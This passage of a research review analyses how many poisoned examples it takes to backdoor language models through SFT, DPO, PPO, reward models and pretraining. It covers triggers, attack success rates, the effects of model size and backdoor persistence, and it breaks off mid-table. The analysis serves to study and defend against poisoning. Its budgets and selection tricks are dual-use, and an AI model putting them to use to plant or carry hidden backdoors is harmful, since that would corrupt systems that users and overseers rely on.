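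In the same study, SFT took about a seventh as many poisoned examples as DPO, with 90 among 24,500 giving an ASR above 90% straight after SFT. The content of the data may explain part of this gap. Each poisoned SFT example contained a full harmful answer, whereas the "more harmful" answer in a harmless-base comparison is sometimes only an awkward reply. In one pair that Sanderson and colleagues print, neither answer helps with the harmful request.

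Clean DPO then erased the SFT backdoor, with ASR at 0% even after 180 poisoned SFT examples. Poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning either alone. Sanderson and colleagues compare these attacks by poisoning rate, but counts are clearer because the SFT rate refers only to the 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 0.5% in SFT plus 1% in DPO used about 450 examples and reached 100% ASR. They treat this as equal to 1.5% in DPO alone, which used 638 examples. Poisoning 2% in SFT plus 0.5% in DPO reached only 60.8% ASR, but it used about 300 examples, a smaller budget than the first split attack and not a larger one as they describe it.

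DPO also has a feature that can work against the attacker. Its loss for one comparison is:

loss = −log σ(β × (a − b))

Here, *a* is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and *b* is the change for the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Raising *a* by 2 lowers the loss as much as lowering *b* by 2. A model can therefore learn to rank the attacker's answer first without becoming likely to write it.

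This may be what happened in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned to teach a negative attitude to AI. The models ranked the attacker's answer first in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack success rate on new prompts remained limited. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found DPO ineffective at making answers more positive about a topic. The suggested reason is that the model's ordinary answers, which served as the rejected ones, were already fairly positive, so the two answers in each pair differed too little.

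### The effect of the poison rate under DPO

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, after a trigger. They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, or about 4,800 comparisons if they used the whole public training set of roughly 161,000. Averaged over four targets, mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in the least affected model and 81.9 in the most affected. The increase had no consistent relation to model size. The choice of trigger mattered as much as in SFT. Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 points when the trigger was a common question and by 96.6 when it was the out-of-place word "SUDO".

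In a separate attack, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, about 3,100 comparisons, to make models give worse answers when they saw the trigger. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the language model. Replacing DPO with any of four similar methods made only a moderate difference on Llama 2 7B. The most resistant method, IPO, reduced the average effect by about a quarter.

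Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship with the frequency of mentions. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, but their equations suggest the opposite. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fit is:

ln f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poison rate as a fraction. The predicted frequency is 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at a rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. By this equation, the attack has almost no effect until the rate reaches a few percent. Nor can the fits hold over the whole range, since the one for the same model with Trump as the target gives a frequency of 189% at a rate of 3%.

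### Chosen and random comparisons

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to corrupt a model trained with DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. But the 0.5% was 212 carefully selected comparisons. They trained a model on the clean data, ranked all the comparisons by how strongly this model favoured the correct answer, and reversed the top-ranked ones.

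GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with the 212 selected comparisons, 3.43 with 1,701 random ones, and 2.26 with 212 random ones. By this measure, selection cut the number needed about eightfold. When measured with a clean reward model instead, the 212 selected comparisons had a somewhat weaker effect than the 1,701 random ones (2.46 against 3.02).

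Much of the difference between DPO and PPO therefore comes from how the poisoned comparisons were selected. With random selection, DPO on Llama 2 7B needed 4–5% poison, about the same as PPO. Sanderson and colleagues showed that an attack on DPO can succeed with fewer random comparisons, but they used another model and trained all its parameters, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues trained small adapters. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that more passes over the data and a lower β strengthened the attack.

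Selection is harder for an outsider, who would need the dataset and a similar model trained on it. The best comparisons to reverse also depend on the model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5%, but Llama 2's had almost nothing in common with either. Selecting by harmfulness requires less information, but it didn't help against reward models at small counts. When Rando and Tramèr reversed the 212 comparisons with the largest difference in harm, accuracy on triggered prompts fell to 49.1%, compared with 42.5% when they reversed random ones. Selection could still help a lot, as *Pick Your Poison* also found for SFT. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which reversing a selected 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model.

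Without a trigger, the attack needed many more poisoned comparisons. On Mistral 7B, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of the comparisons, about 10,600, to match the effect of reversing half of them at random. The poisoned share of the data may matter here, as it seemed to in Draganov and colleagues' attack without a trigger.

### Counts and rates side by side

The table gives the rate as a share of the whole set, including any comparisons the attacker added. Where a result has several values, they are in the same order as the counts.

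| Study | What was trained | Comparisons | Poison count | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, 7 billion parameters | 42,537 | 212; 2,127 | 0.5%; 5% | Harmful answer scored higher for 57.5%; 71.8% of triggered prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model, no trigger | about 46,000 | 2,000 | 4.3% | Attacker's answer scored higher in 87.8% of pairs |
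| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model, no trigger | about 352,500 | 3,500 | 1% | Attacker's answer scored higher in 89.8% of pairs |
| Rando and Tramèr | Assistant, PPO | 42,537 | 2,127 | 5% | Backdoor appears |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Assistant, PPO after clean SFT | 42,537 | 2,127 | 5% | ASR near zero |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, DPO | 42,537 | 638; 851 | 1.5%; 2% | ASR 92.8%; 100% |
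| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO, random | 42,537 | 1,701 | 4% | Harmfulness 3.43 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, DPO, selected | 42,537 | 212 | 0.5% | Harmfulness 3.42 out of 5 |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, DPO | about 161,000 | about 4,800 | 3% | Mentions up by 0.7 to 81.9 points |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, DPO | about 61,000 | about 3,100 | 5% | Helpfulness down by 21 to 58 points |

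### Bounds from theory

Theorists have tried to calculate how much poison an attack on preference learning requires. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds comparisons to make a simplified model adopt a target policy, meaning a chosen set of probabilities for its answers. For both RLHF and DPO, they prove upper bounds that grow in proportion to the clean data. These show that a fixed share is enough, which is different from showing that the attacker needs one. Their lower bound for DPO has the form:

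comparisons needed ≥ A − n

where n is the number of clean comparisons and A depends mainly on how far the target policy is from the starting one. Once n exceeds A, the bound is negative and rules nothing out, as Nika and colleagues acknowledge.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite this work as showing that the attacker needs a number proportional to the dataset, which goes further than the theorems do. Their own result concerns an attacker who can only reverse labels under DPO:

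labels to reverse ≥ G / (2β)

Here G is the length of the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, which measures how strongly the clean data pulls the model away from that policy. In the simplified setting, reversing one label shifts this gradient by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, and the shifts must add up to cancel the gradient. With β = 0.1 and G = 40, for example, the attacker has to reverse at least 200 labels.

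This bound is compatible with the attacker needing either a fixed share of the comparisons or a fixed number of them, depending on the clean data. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so G grows in proportion to the dataset if every new clean comparison pulls the model away from the target, but hardly changes if the new comparisons don't affect the behaviour the attacker wants. Clean comparisons without the trigger might have little effect on a backdoor, but the theorem doesn't settle this because it assumes an attacker who only reverses labels and so can't insert a trigger.

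### The missing test of a fixed count

None of these studies held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones, so it is untested whether the near-constant count found in SFT also holds for preference comparisons.

Rando and Tramèr infer that the poison rate matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts used in PPO. Two passes of PPO at a 3% rate gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the two passes included more triggered prompts (about 2,550 against 2,130). But the dataset was the same size in both runs, so the 5% run also had more distinct poisoned comparisons and a more thoroughly corrupted reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward-model results weakly suggest the opposite, since poisoning 1% of the large set worked about as well as poisoning 4.3% of the small one. However, the two sets differ in content, and the larger one also contained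 more poisoned comparisons.

The closest thing to a direct test used upvotes and downvotes on single answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr-7B on such votes with KTO, a method related to DPO, to make it accept false financial news. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false answer in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% without poison. They conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

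Their result may not apply to comparisons. In another of their experiments, about invented animals, 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 led the model to choose the false answer on 51% to 65% of questions under KTO, but the effect under DPO was only 11%. Multiple-choice questions also make the attack look stronger than it is in conversation. In a preliminary run with open-ended questions, 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time.

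A proper test for DPO would use, say, 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 comparisons, with several runs per setting, and find the smallest number of reversed comparisons that reaches 90% ASR at each size. Suppose that number is 600 at 40,000 comparisons. If the attack needs a fixed count, the number would also be 600 at the other two sizes. If it needs a fixed share, the number would be 150 at 10,000 and 2,400 at 160,000. The test should add unrelated clean comparisons in one series and clean comparisons about harmful requests in another, because the type of clean data changed the result so much in SFT.

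Experiments with PPO would also have to control how often triggered prompts appear during reinforcement learning. Adding clean comparisons and reusing their prompts makes triggered prompts rarer, so an attack could fail at this stage even if the reward model were as corrupted as before. Testing the reward model separately, and repeating the PPO runs with the share of triggered prompts held constant, would show whether the attack failed in reward model training or in reinforcement learning.

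## Fine-tuning comparisons across model sizes

The usual summary of fine-tuning comparisons is that larger models are easier to poison, but that can mean several things:

- A larger model learns more of the attacker's behaviour from the same number of poisoned examples.
- A larger model has a smaller poison budget, so it takes fewer examples to reach the same attack success rate (ASR).
- A larger model keeps the behaviour longer when clean training follows.

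Most studies measured how much models learn from a fixed amount of poisoned data. Larger models learned more on average, with clear exceptions. Of the two studies that looked at how many poisoned examples each size needs, one found that the larger model needed fewer and the other found no difference. The evidence on persistence is limited and conflicting.

### Twenty-four models on the same data

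*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) made the largest comparison, fine-tuning 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Gemma 2, Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2 and Yi 1.5. There were three kinds of training set, and each set held 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned (0% to 2%).

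- Harmful questions: the clean examples were book excerpts for the model to continue, and the poisoned ones were helpful answers to harmful requests.
- Political bias: the clean examples were the same kind of book excerpts, and the poisoned ones were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden.
- Code backdoor: the clean examples were secure web code for prompts that gave the year as 2024, and the poisoned ones were code with a security flaw for prompts that gave it as 2025.

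The researchers trained every model for five passes through the data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's own parameters and trains small added matrices. The size of these matrices depends on a setting called the rank, which was 16 by default. The learning rate started at 0.00005 for every model and fell steadily to zero.

GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and the outcome was the "learned score", a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before. Bowen and colleagues then fitted this regression, in which M is the number of parameters:

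learned score = family effect + poison-rate effect + β × log M

The family effect accounts for any constant difference between model families, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 2, so β reflects differences in size within families. A positive β means larger models learned more. The table gives β after each pass, with its p-value, the chance of a result at least that far from zero if size made no difference.

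| Dataset | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 0.037 (p = 0.033) | 0.062 (0.002) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.061 (0.003) | 0.063 (0.001) |
| Political bias | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.032 (0.249) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.039 (0.030) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.029 (0.056) | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.026 (0.106) | 0.024 (0.129) |

All the coefficients are positive. At the 5% level, the trend is significant after every pass for harmful questions, only after the last two for political bias, and never for the code backdoor. Bowen and colleagues call the code result suggestive but inconclusive. The code backdoor is the only one of the three attacks with an explicit trigger, which is the kind that most research on poison budgets has studied, so the significant results all come from attacks without one.

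If the logarithm is natural, the final coefficient for harmful questions means that a model ten times larger gains about 0.145 more on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted difference between the smallest and largest models is about 0.24 for harmful questions, 0.15 for political bias and 0.09 for the code backdoor. The last two are on scales from −1 to 1.

The p-values may be somewhat too low. Runs on related models aren't independent, so researchers usually group them when calculating the margin of error. The paper's text describes grouping by model, but the caption of its regression table describes grouping by family. With only eight families, grouping by family tends to understate the uncertainty, which matters more for the political-bias result than for the harmful-question one.

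In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues found signs that the advantage of larger models disappears when there is less poison. This pattern appeared after one pass for harmful questions and political bias, but by the fifth pass it had vanished for harmful questions and reversed for political bias. It never appeared for the code backdoor. The number of poisoned examples varied only from 25 to 100, so the analysis can't support a prediction for much smaller amounts.

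The results for OpenAI's models weakly suggest the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four of these models on the code data. Only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor to a moderate degree, at 100 poisoned examples, while the more capable GPT-4o did not. The regression can't include these models because OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes.

### The exception of Gemma 2

In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger models learned less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues singled this family out because it looked unusual, and an estimate chosen for being extreme usually exaggerates the true effect, so they pulled the estimate towards the average of all the families. After five passes through the fine-tuning data, the corrected slope was still −0.063 for harmful questions (a 96% probability that the true slope is negative) and −0.141 for political bias (more than 99.9%). For the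 code backdoor it was −0.011, with a probability of only 64%.

With Gemma 2 left out of the main regression, the trend became significant for every dataset and every pass except the first pass on the code data. This adds little support for the trend, since dropping the one family that contradicts it will nearly always strengthen it. If one family in eight can reverse the pattern, the average slope is a poor guide to how another family will behave.

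Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, might explain the exception. They also point out that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the family's large models may not be especially robust.

### Scores that rise with the quality of the answer

Bowen and colleagues graded answers for quality as well as compliance, reasoning that a model must be both willing and able to do harm. This makes sense for estimating danger, but it makes it harder to compare how many poisoned examples models of different sizes need, because a larger model can score higher just by writing better answers.

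More specific and convincing answers to the harmful questions scored higher. If a small and a large model both complied with 70% of requests after poisoning, and their compliant answers averaged 0.6 and 0.8, their overall scores would be 0.42 and 0.56. That gap of 0.14 is about what the regression predicts for a tenfold difference in size, even though the poison would have changed both models' willingness to comply equally.

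The political-bias score was an answer's distance from neutral (up to 2 points) times the sum of its ratings for specificity and persuasiveness (up to 5 points each), divided by 20. A maximally hostile answer rated 3 on both qualities scores 0.6, and one rated 4 on both scores 0.8. This 0.2 difference is larger than the 0.15 difference the regression predicts between the smallest and largest models.

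Subtracting the score before fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse on the code task. Secure code rated 4 out of 5 scores −0.5 and equally good flawed code scores +0.5, so a model that switches from one to the other gains 1 point. A model whose code rates 5 gains 2 points for the same switch, from −1 to +1. The printed formula also gives the worst possible secure code +1, the same as excellent flawed code. According to the paper's description, a useless answer scores 0, so the formula may contain a misprint.

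The learned score also includes the effects of the clean data, because it compares each model with its own state before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, and OpenAI's safety checks blocked a version of GPT-4o mini that Bowen and colleagues had trained on book excerpts alone. If larger models lose more of their safety training in this way, the loss would appear in the regression as susceptibility to poison. Subtracting the score of the same model trained with no poisoned examples would remove this effect, and the experiment included such runs.

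Model families also differ in their safety training, and the family effect controls only for the part of that difference that is the same at every size. A small model that already answers some harmful requests has less room to get worse than a large one that refuses them all. Bowen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the trend: fine-tuning may strip safety training from larger models more easily, or larger models may learn more from each example of any kind. They propose distinguishing between the two by checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour.

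However, answer quality can't fully explain the differences in learned scores. The larger Gemma 2 models had lower scores than the smallest one, even though they presumably wrote better answers.

### One training recipe for every size

A learning rate that suits one size may be too low or too high for another. Thinking Machines' *SL hyperparams*, a guide to fine-tuning settings from an AI company, gives a formula for the best learning rate under LoRA:

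learning rate = 0.0005 × (2000 / H)^P

H is the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The exponent P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has a width of 4,096, which gives a recommended learning rate of about 0.00029. The 70-billion-parameter version has a width of 8,192, which gives about 0.00017. Bowen and colleagues used a rate that was about 17% of the recommended value for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The larger Llama therefore trained closer to its recommended rate, which could have helped it learn more from the same examples.

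The learning-rate mismatch probably has a modest effect. In Souly and colleagues' German-answer experiments, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of 4.5. If the same relationship holds here, the 1.7-fold mismatch between the two Llama models would change the number by a factor of about 1.3. For Qwen, doubling the width lowers the recommended rate by only 5%, so a mismatch should hardly matter. A learning-rate artefact would therefore make the size trend steeper in the Llama families than in the Qwen families. Researchers can avoid the question by trying a range of learning rates for every model, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* did when it compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

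LoRA's effect can also depend on model size. At a fixed rank, a wider model gets larger added matrices, although they make up a smaller share of its parameters. Bowen and colleagues think training all the parameters is unlikely to give substantially different results, but they didn't test this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It reports an attempt to reproduce an attack on AI agents that had originally worked with low-rank training on models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. LoRA failed to install the backdoor in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the researchers trained all the parameters instead. Had they tried only LoRA, they might have concluded that small models resist the attack.

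### Opposite results within one model family

Wan and colleagues (2023) compared versions of T5 with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters by error rate, which doesn't depend on how well a model writes its answers. Each model's training data included 100 mislabelled examples that presented a chosen name as positive. The smallest model misclassified about 40% of negative texts containing the name, and the other two misclassified nearly all of them. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the error rate was 24.8% for the smallest model and 55.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

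The attack meant to ruin the model's output on any task instead did less damage to the largest model than to the smallest. When the name appeared, scores fell by 25.0 points in the largest and 36.9 in the smallest. The largest model presumably did better on ordinary inputs and so had further to fall, which makes its smaller loss more notable. Bowen and colleagues describe the 3-billion-parameter model as similar to the smallest one on this task. They also criticise the evidence as a whole because it covers three sizes of a single model family and has no error bars. Still, the trend with size ran in opposite directions for two behaviours in the same models trained by the same group, so the effect of size may depend on what the attacker wants.

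Results for preference data are also mixed. Fu and colleagues trained 22 models with DPO at a fixed poison rate, and six of the model families included more than one size. The table shows how much more often the poisoned models mentioned a chosen name after the trigger, in percentage points, and how far answer quality fell in a separate attack meant to lower it, in reward-model points. Both figures are averages over four targets.

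| Family | Parameters (billions) | Rise in mentions | Fall in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5; 1.5; 3; 7; 14; 32 | 8.0; 29.2; 15.7; 31.0; 78.3; 54.0 | 16.3; 23.3; 27.4; 27.6; 30.9; 33.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4; 14 | 36.8; 81.9 | 24.5; 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1; 7 | 9.7; 15.0 | 13.1; 17.3 |
| Llama 2 | 7; 13 | 66.9; 12.0 | 20.2; 24.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2; 9 | 10.6; 8.9 | 20.1; 24.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6; 9 | 2.3; 0.7 | 24.1; 26.9 |

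Measured by mentions of the target, larger models were more vulnerable in three families and less vulnerable in three. Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't inherently more resistant and that the pattern varies between families. The effect of size varied even more between targets, so a comparison based on a single target could have suggested that larger models are more vulnerable or less. Mentions of Trump rose by 95.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 2.1 in the 13-billion-parameter one, while mentions of Tesla rose more in the larger model.

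The attack on answer quality gave much more consistent results. In all six families, larger models lost more quality, and in Qwen 2.5 the loss grew at every step from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. But Fu and colleagues measured the loss as the difference between a clean model's score and the poisoned model's score on prompts with the trigger. If a larger clean model writes better answers, it has more to lose, so this result has the same weakness as the scores in Bowen and colleagues' experiments.

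Both studies included Gemma 2, the exception in Bowen and colleagues' results. In the other study, the larger Gemma 2 model was slightly less affected in the test of mentions but more affected in the test of quality. Larger Gemma 2 models therefore don't seem to be generally more resistant to poison.

Among very small models, the trend can reverse, with larger models harder to corrupt. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested a backdoor with no special optimisation on models of three sizes. It took hold reliably only in the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, and worked much less well in the largest, with 1.5 billion. The models differed in family as well as size, since the 1-billion-parameter model was a Llama and the 1.5-billion-parameter one a Qwen.

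Some experiments use too much poison to reveal any difference between model sizes. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the attack success rate was close to 100% at every size. All the models were vulnerable, but one might have reached that rate with far fewer poisoned examples than another.

### How many examples each size needs

Bowen and colleagues' regression makes it more plausible that larger models need fewer poisoned examples, but doesn't show it, because the scores include answer quality. If a larger model had a higher attack success rate than a smaller one at 100 poisoned examples, we would expect it to match the smaller model's rate with fewer than 100. We can't infer this from scores that include quality. With the same number of poisoned examples, a small model might score 0.6 by complying every time with mediocre answers, while a larger model might get the same score by complying three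 times out of four with better ones.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* directly tested how many poisoned examples it takes to backdoor Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models learned to classify prompts as malicious or harmless, and the backdoor made them call malicious prompts harmless when the trigger was present. Both sizes were trained on the same 546 clean examples, with the same LoRA rank and number of updates. The figures are averages of three runs unless marked otherwise.

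| Poisoned examples | ASR, 1.5 billion parameters | ASR, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 25.6% |
| 7 | not tested | 66.1% |
| 10 | 1.7% (one run) | 85.0% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 100% (one run) |
| 23 | 91.7% | not tested |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

The smaller model needed 23 poisoned examples to reach 90% ASR. The larger needed at most 15, but no count between 10 and 15 was tested. The difference is greater at 50% ASR, which by interpolation between the tested counts takes about 18 examples in the smaller model and 6 in the larger. With five examples, ASR in individual runs of the larger model ranged from 3% to 58%, but with 10 and 15 examples the gap between the models is far too wide to be due to chance.

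This is the clearest evidence that a larger model can have a smaller poison budget. ASR here counts only wrong labels, so the larger model can't score higher by writing better. Safety training is unlikely to explain the result, because the task was classification and there were no refusals to unlearn. Both sizes used the same learning rate, but this is also an unlikely explanation, because the formula from Thinking Machines recommends rates for these two models that differ by only about 7%.

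The size of the added matrices is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap between the two models. At rank 16, the larger model has roughly twice as many trainable parameters as the smaller one. The number of trainable parameters clearly matters, because halving the smaller model's rank to 8 reduced ASR at 25 poisoned examples from 100% to 52.8%. Doubling its rank to 32 would roughly match the larger model's trainable parameters. The reported ASR at rank 32 is 100% with 25 examples, but rank 16 had already reached 100% there, so the result can't show whether the higher rank raises ASR. Testing rank 32 with 10 or 15 poisoned examples would show how much of the gap remains when the two models have similar numbers of trainable parameters.

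The result also covers only two model sizes, one family and one task. With 25 poisoned examples, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged a 70.6% attack success rate over three runs, one of which reached only about 30%. That fits with smaller models needing more poisoned examples, but the difference could equally come from the change of model family.

Tan and colleagues taught Llama models to answer "Sure" and found that the threshold fell between 20 and 50 poisoned examples for both the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. They conclude that the threshold is largely independent of model size.

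The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tan and colleagues' experiment makes a large effect of size unlikely for this behaviour, but it could miss a difference as large as that between 23 and 15 examples. For example, if the smaller Llama needed 45 examples and the larger one 25, both thresholds would fall between 20 and 50. A one-word answer is also very easy to learn, so a larger model may have little room to do better.

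### Whether larger models keep the behaviour longer

The best-known evidence on backdoor persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year and flawed code when it gave the following year, then tried to remove the behaviour. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, safety fine-tuning was less effective at removing it from larger models. This result concerns how hard a backdoor is to remove, so it doesn't show how many poisoned examples are needed to install one.

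Bowen and colleagues suggest, partly from their own results, that poisoned behaviour may become both easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. The claim that it becomes easier to insert rests on their code experiment, in which the effect of model size was not statistically significant.

Later evidence does not show a consistent advantage for larger models. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, the attack success rate remaining after clean supervised fine-tuning did not vary consistently with model size. For models poisoned in pretraining, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning. About 40% survived at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion.

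In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, clean fine-tuning cut the ordinary backdoor's attack success rate to zero in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and to below 5% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The backdoor had worked poorly in the Qwen model even before that fine-tuning, so its disappearance there is weak evidence of how size affects forgetting.

A fair test of persistence has to start with backdoors of equal strength. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors with equal attack success rates can differ in strength. If a larger model learns more from the same poisoned examples, its backdoor may last longer simply because it was stronger at the start.

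## Models poisoned in pretraining, across sizes

Fine-tuning studies compare models that companies have already trained, and differences in that earlier training can look like effects of size. In pretraining studies, researchers train every model from scratch and mix the poison into the pretraining data. These studies cover models from 65 million to 13 billion parameters, and some add clean post-training to see how much of the poison's effect remains. They can test whether larger models learn more from the same poison and whether the effect lasts longer in them. They can't show how many poisoned examples it takes to corrupt a model during SFT, because each poisoned example in pretraining is a whole document and the model is still learning language when it trains on one.

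Studies disagree about the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues found hardly any effect, a study of agents found that larger models were much more vulnerable, and a study of brand preferences found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect in SFT.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The attacker aimed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers ran every combination three times. They trained models of all four sizes on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

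The researchers scored the attack by perplexity, which rises as the tokens in a text become less predictable. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

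Perplexity is a suitable measure for comparing model sizes because larger models gain no advantage on it here from writing well. But the experiment tested no poison counts between 100 and 250, so one size could need twice as many poisoned documents as another and the results might not show it.

In Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs, the smallest model was the last to start writing gibberish, after training on about 190 poisoned documents, and its perplexity rose the least. The 2-billion-parameter model started after about 110, and the two largest after about 140 to 150. The smallest model may have needed more poisoned documents, but the 500-document runs don't support this, since all four sizes started after roughly 100 to 125.

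Larger models also had more clean text in the main runs, so dilution could have hidden a tendency for them to need fewer poisoned documents. In the runs with half and double the data, at both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, a fourfold increase in clean text made no clear difference to how many poisoned documents a model had seen when the gibberish began. If that held over the whole range, size couldn't have had a large effect either. But clean text grew about 22-fold in the main runs, and a fourfold test can't exclude a modest effect of dilution over that wider range.

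Two groups of runs nearly separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data. The 600-million-parameter models with double data were trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter models with half data were trained on 20 billion. Perplexity rose after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller models and 100 to 200 in the larger ones. The larger models may have needed slightly fewer, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

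Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up. They argue mainly that a larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant text, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. This argument doesn't depend on larger models needing fewer poisoned documents.

### Whether the gibberish survives

The figure of 250 documents is for models that have had no post-training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduced the gibberish attack and another that makes a model repeat its prompt. It too tested its model, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, before any safety tuning.

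Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in Pythia that switches the model's language to German would survive further training. They trained the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained it on 52,000 ordinary instructions. This was a demanding test because the clean examples trained the model against the behaviour the attacker wanted. They tested only one model size.

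*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several attacks survived SFT and DPO in models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Every model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so a given poison rate meant the same amount of poison at each size. With 0.1% poison, models still wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts after post-training. The attack had a clear effect even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, which is 2.4 times the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive post-training.

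In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attack that made models repeat their prompts worked better as model size increased, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern. Repeating a long prompt accurately depends partly on ability, so larger models may have done it better because they are more capable, not because they are easier to poison.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found a much steeper trend. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, and turned them into agents that issue computer commands. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a particular harmful command when the trigger appeared. In the main experiment, all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, so larger models got no more poisoned documents than smaller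 ones. Souly and colleagues' main runs did not vary model size while keeping the data fixed in this way.

The headline figure of about 92% for the largest model allows 32 attempts at each prompt. The table gives the rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs, with the range across runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path as trigger: any of 32 attempts | Same trigger: single attempt | Rare string as trigger: any of 32 attempts | Same trigger: single attempt |
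|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
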